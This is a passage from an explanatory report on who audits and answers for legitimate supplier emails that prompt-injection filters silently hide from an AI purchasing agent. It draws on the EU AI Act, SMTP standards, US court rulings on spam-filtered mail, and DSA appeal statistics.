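The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device.

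The rules won't apply to most systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

The manufacturer's purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, because ordering parts isn't among the listed uses, but an agent that reads job applications probably is. Applications contain many requests, such as "Please consider me for the post", so a detector could remove one for the same reason it removed the supplier's email. The applicant would lose the chance of a job without anyone assessing the application.

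*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to monitoring the system after its sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

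The article doesn't mention upstream filters. Removing an application seems relevant to identifying risks, so there is a good case for logging it. But if the employer bought the filter separately, a lawyer could argue that the filter's log isn't a log of the high-risk system. An employer would be wise to keep the record either way, since it may need to explain why an applicant received no answer.

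Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, who must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Both articles allow exceptions in other law, particularly data protection law. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection site, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. Microsoft's 180-day default for Copilot's audit records would fall just short if a company relied on them for a high-risk use, because six months is always at least 181 days.

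Article 26 also requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. An employer that sets a filter's threshold arguably has some of this control. If the filter removed more applications from people who write in a second language, the agent's input would no longer represent the applicants.

Silent removal also fits poorly with the duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to monitor it, detect anomalies and override its output. If a filter silently removes one of 41 applicants, a recruiter can override the agent's ranking of the remaining 40 but can't tell from the ranking that someone is missing.

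Companies can't yet follow a finished technical standard. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a related European one was out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* says the international standard sets out common requirements and an information model for recording events.

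*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors aren't enough when people and AI share the work, and that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight. This is a reason to record who received each notice and who released an item, as well as what the software did.

### Auditing by sample

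A company whose filter withholds 13 items a month can read them all. For a filter that withholds thousands, an auditor can read a random sample to estimate the error share (the fraction of withheld items that were legitimate).

If 300 randomly chosen items contain no mistake, the error share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The reason is that with an error share of exactly 1%, each item would have a 99% chance of being a correct removal, and the chance of 300 in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher error share would make a clean sample even less likely. When the sample does contain mistakes, the upper limit rises:

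| Mistakes in 300 withheld items | Share in the sample | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 1.0% |
| **1** | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| **3** | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| **10** | 3.3% | 5.6% |

The error share isn't the false-positive rate, which divides the same mistakes by all the legitimate items screened. The two can be very far apart:

| | Legitimate items screened | Legitimate items withheld | All items withheld | False-positive rate | Error share |
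|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Few attacks** | 99,900 | 999 | 1,081 | 1% | 92% |
| **Many attacks** | 1,000 | 400 | 50,400 | 40% | 0.8% |

The first row is the earlier example of a detector that screens 100,000 outputs, 100 of which contain an injection. The second is an invented public mailbox that receives 50,000 malicious messages, all of which the filter catches. A sample of 300 messages withheld from this mailbox would probably contain only two or three legitimate ones. An auditor might call the filter excellent based on that sample, although it had withheld 40% of the legitimate mail. To calculate the false-positive rate, the auditor also needs to know how many messages were withheld and how many legitimate ones passed, which is another reason to log passed items.

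The sample should come from the decision log instead of the quarantine folder. The folder no longer contains items that have expired or that someone has released. Released items are the most likely to have been quarantined by mistake, so a sample from the folder would make the filter look better than it is. If the log lists an item whose text is gone, the auditor should report it as impossible to check instead of replacing it with another.

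Auditors can read a larger share of the items that matter most, as long as they weight the results. Suppose the filter withheld 2,000 messages, 100 of them from known suppliers. The auditor reads all 100 and finds 12 mistakes, then reads 200 of the other 1,900 and finds one. That one mistake represents about 9.5 in the larger group, so the estimate is 21.5 mistakes in 2,000 messages, or 1.1%. Dividing 13 mistakes by 300 messages would give 4.3%, which is far too high.

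The person reviewing the sample shouldn't see the score or the filter's decision, because a score of 0.97 can make a harmless sentence look suspicious. Mixing withheld and passed items in the same batch helps hide the decision. Having two people judge the same 50 items would also be useful, since frequent disagreement would show that the company hasn't defined clearly enough what counts as a mistake.

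Auditors can use the passed items in the batch to look for attacks that the filter missed, but a small random sample is weak evidence. In the example with few attacks, the filter passed about 98,900 outputs, including 18 injections, or about one in 5,500. A random sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance of including even one. A sample with no injections would rule out an injection share above 1%, but 1% of the passed outputs is almost 1,000. Auditors will find more injections by also reading the passed items that scored just below the threshold. For a sanitizer, the sample of passed text should include the originals so that the auditor can see what the sanitizer cut.

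### Language models as auditors

Companies with thousands of runs may want a language model to read them, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, published in August 2026, gives a reason to be careful. The researchers studied models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations against the transcript. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a version with one error. In 298 pairs the flawed note omitted a fact, such as an allergy, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered statement.

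They tested eight designs for the checking model, or judge. The designs varied in whether the judge looked for missing facts as well as unsupported ones, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The first measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The designs achieved 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

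In practice an auditor has one note to check and no correct version to compare it with. The table shows what happened then, for some of the eight designs and for two methods that worked better:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged (%) | Correct notes that it flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict on unsupported content only** | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| **Verdict on unsupported and missing content** | 40.3 | 31.8 |
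| **Score for both, combined from eight answers** | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| **List the facts, then check each one, in several steps** | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| **The same procedure in a single prompt** | 36.9 | 6.2 |

Telling a judge to look for missing content mostly made it flag more notes of both kinds. The two better methods first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. The single prompt also had more room to reason than the eight basic designs.

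The list has to be selective. A crude version with about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of the correct notes, because no real note includes everything that was said. Even the better methods failed when the note mentioned the omitted fact elsewhere. The same could happen in supplier mail if a sanitizer cut the request from the body but left "Confirmation needed" in the subject line.

The results are somewhat limited because most come from one family of models. With a Gemini model, one of the basic designs caught about 20% of the omissions while flagging no more than 3.6% of the correct notes, although that model was also allowed more reasoning. The lead author works at Composo, which uses a judge of this kind in its own evaluations. People may not do much better. The paper cites another study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of planted errors, but they found omissions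 about as often as other mistakes.

These judges had the full transcript. Asking an audit model that sees only the agent's log whether the agent missed anything is likely to be even less useful. The company should give the model the original messages and have it list every request, deadline and change of terms, then check whether the agent's report or actions dealt with each one. An ordinary text comparison can show which of these items the filter removed. The model shouldn't have any tools while it reads withheld text, because some of that text may be a real injection.

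A clean result from such an audit is weak evidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs contain an important omission and the single-prompt method performs as well as it did on the medical notes. It would flag about 18 of the 50, along with 59 runs in which nothing was missing. A person would have to read all 77 to confirm those 18, and the other 32 omissions would go undetected unless the random sample included them. The company would also have to measure these rates on its own runs, because the thresholds that worked on the researchers' test notes didn't work on notes from commercial products.

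## Who answers for a legitimate message that vanished

A good record can show that the detector removed the supplier's email, but the manufacturer has still lost the parts, and someone has to bear that loss. Email operators faced this problem long before anyone used AI agents, and US courts have ruled on several messages that spam filters diverted or deleted.

### What a mail server takes on

Mail servers pass messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. Once the receiving server has the whole message, it replies "250 OK". Under *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the standard also known as RFC 5321, the server accepts responsibility for the message by sending this reply. It must then deliver the message or pass it on, and must not lose it because of a crash. If delivery fails later, the server must notify the sender.

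Klensin accepts that operators drop some mail without telling anyone, because many servers receive far more spam than wanted mail. But he calls the practice "extremely dangerous" and would limit it to cases where there is very high confidence that a message is seriously fraudulent or otherwise inappropriate. A prompt injection detector may not come close to that level of confidence. In the earlier example with one injection per 1,000 outputs, fewer than 8% of a fairly good detector's alarms were correct.

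Another of Klensin's rules makes wrongly flagged mail more likely to vanish. By default, a server shouldn't send a non-delivery report for a message it has judged hostile, unless the report is likely to be useful. The rule makes sense for real attacks, because attackers often forge the return address, so the report would go to a stranger. But a supplier whose email looks like an attack won't get a report either.

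The IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft replacement, repeats the warning about silent dropping but also lets a server drop messages that "pose a significant risk". An operator could argue that this includes suspected prompt injections, but would still need very high confidence to drop them.

Both texts are technical standards, not laws, and they cover mail in transit. A detector between the mailbox and the agent acts after delivery, so neither text requires the detector's operator to tell anyone what it removed.

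### What the sender finds out

The supplier learns very different things depending on how the receiving system handles unwanted mail:

| What the receiving system does | What the sender learns | Who can still recover the message |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuses it during delivery** | The sending server gets an error code and can report the failure | The sender, who can try another route |
| **Accepts it, then sends a bounce** | The message failed, if the bounce arrives and the sender reads it | The sender, after some delay |
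| **Puts it in the spam folder** | Nothing | The recipient |
| **Quarantines it** | Nothing | The recipient or an administrator, until it expires |
| **Deletes it** | Nothing | Nobody at the receiving end |

In the last three cases, the sending server has already received "250 OK". If a supplier asks its own administrator what happened, the administrator will say that the manufacturer's server accepted the email, which is true but may make the manufacturer's silence look like neglect.

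Refusing a message during delivery avoids relying on a return address that may be forged, because the sending server is still connected. However, the gateway has to finish scanning while that server waits. Klensin asks servers to answer quickly, since a sending server that gives up may send the message again and create a duplicate. A slow classifier is therefore easier to run after the gateway has accepted the message, but by then the gateway can no longer refuse it.

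The sender can't easily solve this alone. SMTP has an extension for requesting a delivery report, but few mail systems have adopted it, according to *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026). Even a positive report would only show that the email reached the mailbox, not that the agent read it.

### How much email disappeared

Agarwal, Padmanabhan and Joseph (2007), in *Addressing Email Loss with SureMail*, measured how often email vanished without a trace. They set up 46 accounts at 22 domains, including universities, free mail services and a private company, and wrote a program that sent messages between randomly chosen accounts. The text came from 1,266 business emails made public in the legal proceedings against the energy company Enron. About a third of the messages had an attachment.

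The largest of their three experiments ran for 29 days in September and October 2006. Of 203,454 emails sent, 3,648 never arrived in an inbox or a junk folder. The researchers subtracted 1,216 bounces and 363 emails between pairs of accounts that could never reach each other. That left 2,069 silent losses, or 1.02%. The loss rates in the two earlier experiments were 0.71% and 0.91%. At 1%, someone who sends 30 emails a day would lose about 110 a year.

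To find the cause, the researchers obtained special access to four accounts at msn.com. Two had the normal content filter and lost 3.25% and 3.02% of their mail. On the other two, the filter only tagged the messages it would have thrown away, and these accounts lost 0.37% and 0.41%. Counting the tagged messages as lost raises those figures to 3.00% and 3.15%, almost the same as on the normal accounts. The content filter therefore caused nearly nine-tenths of the loss at this provider. The researchers had no such access at other providers.

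Most of the emails that went missing more than 10% of the time seemed to contain business proposals, stock details or news about Enron. Business proposals are a normal part of supplier mail, so the average loss rate may understate how much mail a purchasing department loses.

The study probably underestimated the loss. All the accounts had written to one another before, and mail from first-time senders may be lost more often. The researchers also turned off junk filtering or put their own addresses on a list of trusted senders wherever they could. They describe an earlier study by Lang that found a similar silent loss of 0.69% across 40 accounts, although its emails had no body text and may have looked like spam. All these measurements are about 20 years old, so they are weak evidence of the rate today. The msn.com comparison is still a good model for a company that wants to know how much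 legitimate mail its own filter loses, because it separates the filter's losses from all the others.

Agarwal and colleagues also built software that sends a 64-byte fingerprint of each email separately from the email. If the fingerprint arrives and the email doesn't, the software tells the recipient who sent the missing email. They chose to alert the recipient rather than the sender because many people don't want senders to know when they read their mail. Both sides have to install the software, which is a lot to ask of every supplier. Numbering messages would also reveal some losses, since a buyer who has messages 41 and 43 from a supplier would know to ask about 42.

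### A court order lost in Florida

The Florida District Court of Appeal's *Emerald Coast Utilities Authority v. Bear Marcus Pointe, LLC* (2017) is about a law firm whose mail server probably deleted a court order. The firm, Odom & Barlow, represented a utility in a dispute over land. On 18 March 2014 the trial court ordered the utility to pay legal fees, and two days later the court clerk emailed the order to the lawyers on both sides. The utility's lawyers said they didn't see it until the deadline to appeal had passed. They asked the trial court to reissue the order to restart the appeal period.

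The firm had installed its own mail server with a built-in spam filter. Since 2011 the filter had permanently deleted anything it classified as spam, without notifying the recipient. William Hankins, the firm's technical consultant, had advised Richard Barlow against this setting because the filter was very unreliable and could delete legitimate mail. He also recommended an outside filtering service, which Barlow turned down because of the cost.

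Nobody could prove what had happened to the email. The clerk's log showed that the firm's server had accepted it, and the opposing lawyers had received their copies. But the firm had set its server not to keep logs, to save disk space, and had no backups. An expert who examined the server found neither the email nor any sign that someone had destroyed it. He thought the server had more likely than not received the email. Hankins thought the filter might have deleted it.

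Another expert, James Todd, told the court that after the "250 OK" exchange, the recipient has sole control of the message, as if someone had put a letter in its mailbox. He also testified that he would make a client sign a waiver before setting up a filter that deleted mail in this way.

The utility needed to show "excusable neglect", a legal term for a mistake that a court can forgive. The trial court refused to forgive this one, and the appeal court upheld the refusal. It held that the trial court could find that the firm had made "a conscious decision to use a defective email system" to save money, which isn't excusable. It also held that the firm should have checked the court's website. The opposing lawyers had a paralegal do this every three weeks, and the same routine would have revealed the order in time.

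The firm's refusal to buy an online backup service, at about $700 to $1,200 a year, is weaker evidence than the opinion suggests. The court counted it among the rejected recommendations. But Hankins, the consultant, made that recommendation in 2015, after the order had disappeared, so following it couldn't have saved the appeal. Hankins's warning about the filter is enough to support the result.

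The loss fell on the utility, which hadn't chosen the filter. The court didn't decide whether the firm owed its client compensation.

### Cases on both sides

A similar excuse had succeeded seven years earlier. In *Pace et al. vs. AIG* (2010), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a law firm's mail system had put notice of a ruling into a folder for blocked email. The lead lawyer found the ruling on the court's public list of filings three weeks after the appeal deadline and asked for more time a week later. Judge David Coar called the question close but granted the extension.

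The firm could show what had gone wrong, because its IT manager provided a sworn statement and a screenshot showing that the mail system had classified the notice as spam. The case had also been inactive from July 2008 to March 2010, so the lawyers had less reason to watch the docket closely, and the short delay didn't harm the other side. Odom & Barlow had none of these advantages. It knew that an order was coming, and its settings had left no evidence of what the filter did.

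Courts may also be more forgiving when the sender is at fault. FindLaw's *8th Circuit Reopens Appeal After E-Filing Notice Snafu* describes an appeal that a federal court reopened after several lawyers said they had never received emailed notices. The evidence suggested that the trial court's new filing system was at fault.

Most of the other rulings went against the recipient. ABA Journal's *5th Circuit warns of 'cautionary tale for every attorney'* reports two of these. In one, defective antivirus software had diverted a court's emails to a lawyer's spam folder, and the software's purpose made no difference to the result.

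The closest case to a modern quarantine is the Eleventh Circuit's *Mesfin Shibeshi v. ETrade Securities, LLC* (2025). A lawyer told the trial court that he had never received notice of the other side's motion. He learned only after losing that argument that his firm's mail system had been quarantining the court's notices. The appeals court held that the other side had served the motion by filing it in the trial court's electronic system. Under the local rules, lawyers had to monitor their own spam filters, and this lawyer hadn't looked at the docket for at least three and a half months after the deadline for such motions.

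These cases are an imperfect guide for a manufacturer. Lawyers have special duties to courts, and they can check a public docket that doesn't pass through a spam filter, while purchasing departments have no such list of their suppliers' requests. The rulings also decide whether a party gets a second chance in court, not who must pay for a lost order.

### When a message counts as received

Two sets of rules on electronic contracts say more directly when a message has arrived. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model statute from 1999 that almost every US state has adopted. Under section 15, a message counts as received when three conditions are met:

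- It has entered a system that the recipient has designated, or uses, for messages of that type.
- The recipient is able to retrieve it from that system.
- It is in a form that the system can process.

A message can meet these conditions even if no individual knows that it has arrived.

Where the UN Electronic Communications Convention of 2005 applies to a contract between businesses in different countries, article 10 treats a message as received when the addressee becomes able to retrieve it at an address they have designated. The convention presumes that they can retrieve the message once it reaches the address, but they can try to prove otherwise. If the sender used a different address belonging to the addressee, the message counts as received only once the addressee also knows it was sent there.

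The table applies both rules to the supplier's email. The results are an interpretation of the texts, not court rulings.

| What happened to the email | Section 15 | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector hid it from the agent, but it stayed in the mailbox** | Received | Received |
| **The gateway quarantined it, and only an administrator can release it** | Probably received | Probably received, but easier to dispute |
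| **The gateway accepted it and deleted it at once** | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| **The server refused it during delivery** | Not received | Not received |

In the original example, the manufacturer has almost no argument, because the email was in the buyer's mailbox and neither rule requires the agent to have read it.

A quarantined message is a harder case. The recipient of a business email is normally the company, which can retrieve the message because the administrator works for it. The manufacturer could reply that nobody can retrieve a message without knowing it exists. That argument is weak under section 15, which doesn't require anyone to be aware of the message. It is somewhat stronger under article 10, because the supplier wrote to the manufacturer's address and nobody can open the message there. It would be stronger still if an outside company held the quarantine and the manufacturer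 had no right to release messages. Expiry after 15 days probably changes nothing, because receipt came earlier.

No court appears to have decided whether a message that only an administrator can release counts as received under either rule. In the Illinois case, the lawyers first argued that they never received the blocked notice, then conceded that they had. That concession concerned a rule of court procedure, and *Shibeshi* was also decided under court rules.

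Read literally, both rules favour a company that deletes suspicious mail at once over one that quarantines it, because nobody can retrieve a deleted message. Judges may well resist that result. In the Florida case, the court treated the order as delivered to a mailbox once the server had accepted it, even though the filter had probably deleted it.

The supplier asked for a confirmation and didn't get one, so it was presumably free to sell the parts whether or not its email counted as received. Receipt matters more when a message changes someone's rights. Suppose a contract lets the supplier raise its prices unless the manufacturer objects within ten days of receiving notice. If the detector hides the notice from the agent, the ten days run anyway and the manufacturer pays the higher price.

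### Whose act is it when the agent acts?

An agent that misses a message may also act wrongly, for example by ordering a part that the supplier has just discontinued. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the Model Law, if the two parties have agreed how to attribute an automated system's actions, their agreement applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The manufacturer uses the purchasing agent to place orders, so the order would be the manufacturer's.

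Under another provision, the other party can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user couldn't reasonably have expected. If an agent that normally orders 100 parts suddenly orders 100,000, the supplier should probably ask before shipping them. The provision would seldom help the user when a filter makes a mistake, because the mistake is usually invisible from outside. The supplier has no reason to suspect that an ordinary order resulted from a missing email.

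These rules leave two gaps in the supplier case. They attribute actions, but the agent's mistake was failing to reply. They also apply between the parties to a contract, so they don't determine whether the manufacturer can recover its loss from the company that sold it the filter.

### What each party knew and could have changed

Five parties had some part in the loss of the supplier's email:

| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
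|---|---|---|
| **Supplier** | The deadline, and that no reply had come | Phoned before selling the parts |
| **Filter vendor** | How its detector performed in its own tests | Published error rates for tool outputs, and made notices the default |
| **Manufacturer** | That suppliers send requests with deadlines, and that the agent would read them | Measured the errors, chosen another action for flagged mail, and set up a second check |
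| **Model provider** | How its model behaves when content is missing | Trained the model to report visible gaps |
| **Buyer** | Which parts were urgent | Opened the mailbox or called the supplier |

The model provider had the least influence here. Its model never received the request, and because the filter removed it silently, the model had no visible gap to report. If the provider's own classifier had removed the text, the provider would be in the filter vendor's position.

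The buyer could have prevented the loss most easily but had no reason to act, because the agent had reported that no supplier needed a reply. Blaming the buyer would make sense only if the company had told its buyers to check the mailbox and given them time to do it.

### Should the deployer be responsible?

Only the deployer, here the manufacturer, could have both known about the risk and changed most of what caused it. It decided to let an agent read supplier mail, could have tested the filter on that mail, and benefits from the time the agent saves. If others bore the loss when messages vanished, the manufacturer would have little reason to count them. US courts have reasoned similarly about email. In a 2021 ruling quoted in 600 Camp's *Get Your E-Notices* (2021), the Fifth Circuit found a lawyer "plainly in the best position" to keep his own email working.

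But deployers often have less control than this assumes. A filter such as Microsoft's may be running only because it is on by default, and the companies that use it can't inspect the classifier or predict what it will flag. The vendor can correct a common false alarm once for all its customers, while each customer can only add exceptions after losing mail. Customers are also more likely to notice a missed attack than a missing email, so a vendor that faces no consequences for false alarms has a reason to block too much.

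In *Hanniford, Hanniford v. United Services Automobile Association*, a later ruling by the same Florida court, Kelsey (2025) observes that judges more often excuse technical failures beyond a lawyer's control than mistakes within it. She describes the Florida firm's use of its filter as an intentional decision to save money. No court appears to have decided whether leaving a vendor's default setting in place counts as such a decision. A judge might see it as reasonable trust in a specialist, at least until the company learns that the filter is removing legitimate mail.

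It makes sense for the deployer, here the manufacturer, to answer to outsiders and for the vendor to answer to the deployer. The supplier can't tell whether the gateway, the detector or the agent failed, and it has no contract with the companies that made them. The manufacturer can find out, and it can claim against the vendor if, for example, the vendor changed a default without warning or gave false error rates. This works only if the manufacturer keeps the filter's log and its contract with the vendor allows such a claim. Software contracts often limit the vendor's liability to far less than a lost order is worth, so the manufacturer should negotiate that limit before it buys.

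No court appears to have ruled on a loss caused by a filter that hid a message from an AI agent. Until one does, companies can settle much of the question by contract. Section 15 lets the parties set their own rule for receipt, and the UN convention also allows for agreement. The manufacturer and its suppliers could agree that any request with a deadline must also go through the order system, or that a supplier will phone before it releases reserved stock, since a call costs far less than a dispute over receipt.

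### Duties to assign before the agent starts work

In the Florida case, the firm had a consultant who understood the danger but couldn't change the setting, and nobody had the job of looking for missing orders. A company can avoid this by giving each duty to a named person. For the manufacturer, the list might look like this:

| Duty | Who could have it | What should exist before launch |
|---|---|---|
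| **Choose the threshold and what happens to flagged mail** | Heads of purchasing and security, jointly | A written decision with the measured error rates |
| **Answer technical warnings about the filter** | The same two people | A written reply to each warning, with reasons |
| **Watch for changes to the vendor's defaults** | Mail administrator | A test to run after each change |
| **Review quarantined supplier mail** | Mail administrator | A daily time limit |
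| **Act on notices of withheld mail** | Buyer | A way to reach the original message |
| **Look for messages that never arrived** | Buyer | A weekly check of open orders with the main suppliers |
| **Help suppliers who get no reply** | Purchasing office | A phone number that suppliers know about |
| **Preserve the evidence after a complaint** | Someone outside the security team | Authority to stop the deletion of records |
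| **Suspend the filter or the agent** | A manager on call | Written conditions for doing so |

Each person needs a deputy, because the supplier's deadline still applies when the buyer is on holiday. The weekly check works for the manufacturer as the docket did for the Florida paralegal, because it doesn't depend on the filter. But it can miss a request that arrives on Tuesday and expires on Friday, so the buyer should check urgent orders more often.

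The company should also decide in advance which department pays for a lost order. If the security team sets the threshold and the purchasing department bears the losses, the security team will hear about every attack that gets through but have little reason to care about false alarms. Charging losses from attacks and from false alarms to the same budget would give whoever sets the threshold a reason to weigh them against each other.

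## What content moderation shows about notice and appeal

However well the manufacturer assigns these duties, no one can correct a filter's mistake until someone learns of it. Social media platforms have the same problem when they remove or hide posts. In the EU, they must now tell users why they restricted a post, reconsider the decision on request and take part in outside reviews. The published results show how far people can rely on complaints to reveal errors.

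### How platforms came to owe reasons

In May 2018, a coalition of campaign groups and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, which call on platforms to release figures on what they remove, notify each affected user and offer a way to appeal. Twelve large companies, including Apple, Google and Facebook's owner Meta, have endorsed them. Under a longer second version, a notice should identify the content, name the rule it broke and explain how the platform found it. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. The principles also call for a notice, where appropriate, in place of the removed post, which would inform readers as well as the author.

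The principles are voluntary, but in 2022 the EU made similar duties law in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, applies when a hosting service removes a post, blocks access to it or ranks it lower because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. The service must give the author a "clear and specific statement of reasons" by the date the restriction begins. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision.

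The duty also covers hidden restrictions. The Act's preamble mentions "shadow banning", in which a platform limits who can see a user's posts without the user knowing. X did this to Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, in October 2023 after he shared a news article about an EU proposal against child sexual abuse material. X didn't tell him, and he found out because other people could no longer find his account in search suggestions. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in his favour, holding that X had not given him a proper statement of reasons.

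### The exception for spam-like content

Article 17 doesn't apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which the preamble describes as material that someone spreads by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. Content must be deceptive, high-volume and commercial to fall under this exception. The exception therefore doesn't cover a price list that a supplier sends to 500 customers, because it isn't deceptive, or a single forged invoice, because it isn't high-volume.

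The weakness of this exception is that the platform decides when it applies. If a classifier mislabels a legitimate post as spam, the platform may remove the post and also conclude that it owes the author no explanation. The Santa Clara Principles allow a similar exception for spam, phishing and malware, provided the platform states the exception clearly in its rules.

A company might copy the exception by sending notices about doubtful messages but not about "obvious" attacks. That would hide its detector's highest-scoring mistakes, such as PIGuard's maximum score for "Password updated." Whether the buyer gets a notice should therefore not depend on the score.

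### Authors who never noticed

Reddit doesn't automatically tell authors when a volunteer moderator removes a post, and the post stays visible on the author's own profile. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) studied how authors react to removals. The researchers' software collected recent posts from randomly chosen communities, waited three hours, and messaged the authors whose posts had disappeared. Of the 907 people in the final sample, 41.8% hadn't noticed the removal until they received the message, and only 39.7% said the moderators had given them an explanation.

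About 60% of the users thought the removal of their post was unfair, and 24% thought it was fair. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to call it fair and slightly more likely to say they would post again. Whether they thought a person or a bot had provided the explanation made no significant difference.

The survey doesn't prove that explanations caused the better attitudes, because moderators who explain their decisions may also make better ones. Only 8.2% of those contacted replied, and annoyed authors may have been more likely to answer. Some authors who hadn't noticed the removal might have noticed it later, since the researchers wrote to them within hours. Even so, these authors could have checked whether their posts were still there, whereas a supplier can't check what the manufacturer's agent received.

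### Complaints and outside review

Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after they inform the user of a decision. If a platform removes content without telling the user, that period never starts. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms can't use automated tools alone to make them.

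Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decisions aren't binding, but the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins.

Many users who complain succeed. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints since the rules took effect. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* uses the platforms' own reports to calculate a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, including partial reversals. For outside review, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers its own decisions, and *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights, a Berlin body.

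| Who reviewed the decisions | What the figure covers | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Platforms themselves** | 165 million appeals since the rules took effect | 30% |
| **Platforms themselves** | 45.3 million complaints, second half of 2025 | 39.1% |
| **Outside bodies** | Closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 | 52% |
| **Appeals Centre Europe** | 2,907 cases with the content available, April 2025 to March 2026 | 59% |
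| **Appeals Centre Europe** | All 10,285 decisions in the same period | 88% |
| **User Rights** | Cases with a full legal review, 2025 | 72.1% |
| **User Rights** | All concluded cases, 2025 | 84.4% |

The two figures for Appeals Centre Europe differ because 72% of its decisions were defaults, in which the centre ruled for the user without reviewing the post because the platform hadn't supplied the content. The 59% figure also combines several kinds of complaint. The centre overturned 52% of the post removals it reviewed, 35% of the account suspensions and 63% of the decisions to leave a reported post up. The 52% for post removals is the closest comparison to a filter removing a supplier's email.

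Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the platform will comply. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled the content in line with User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. User Rights staff co-wrote the article with Tremau, which sells moderation software, so both have an interest in showing that outside review is needed. The difference between platforms still shows why an appeal process needs someone to check that a released message actually arrived.

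### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

None of these percentages gives the share of all removals that were wrong, because only some people appeal. Suppose that a share e of removals are mistakes. Authors appeal against a share a of the mistakes and a share b of the correct removals. If the reviewers always decide correctly, then:

overturn rate = ea / [ea + (1 − e)b]

The result equals e only if a and b are equal, which is rare because people who know they broke no rule have more reason to appeal.

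In this invented example, a filter removes 10,000 messages, of which 1,000 are legitimate. The error share is therefore 10% in every row.

| How people can appeal | Appeals against mistakes | Appeals against correct removals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A short form** | 50 (5%) | 90 (1%) | 36% |
| **A long form with documents** | 20 (2%) | 9 (0.1%) | 69% |
| **No notice, so nobody appeals** | 0 | 0 | Cannot be calculated |

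The long form almost doubles the overturn rate, although the filter hasn't changed. A manager could also divide successful appeals by all removals, which gives 0.5% with the short form, 0.2% with the long one and 0% with no notice. By that measure, the filter seems to improve as appealing becomes harder, and seems perfect when removals are silent. Successful appeals give only a minimum count of the filter's mistakes, here 50, 20 and 0 of the 1,000 it made.

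Meta has a better way to estimate its errors. Its reviewers label a sample of the content it has acted on, whether or not anyone appealed, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the company's January estimate that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. At the end of the first half of 2026, the averages were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

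These figures depend on Meta's own reading of its rules, and the December 2024 estimate left out action against large-scale spam attacks. The estimate would therefore omit honest users whom Meta mistook for part of such an attack, and Meta might not have told them why it acted against them.

By Meta's count, about 9% of Facebook removals were wrong, but Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. Both figures can be right. If they described the same posts, the formula would imply that a wrongly removed post was about 12 times as likely as a correctly removed one to reach a full review. The figures cover different periods, countries and reviewers, so the 12 only illustrates how much of the gap could come from which removals reach review.

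### The case for secrecy

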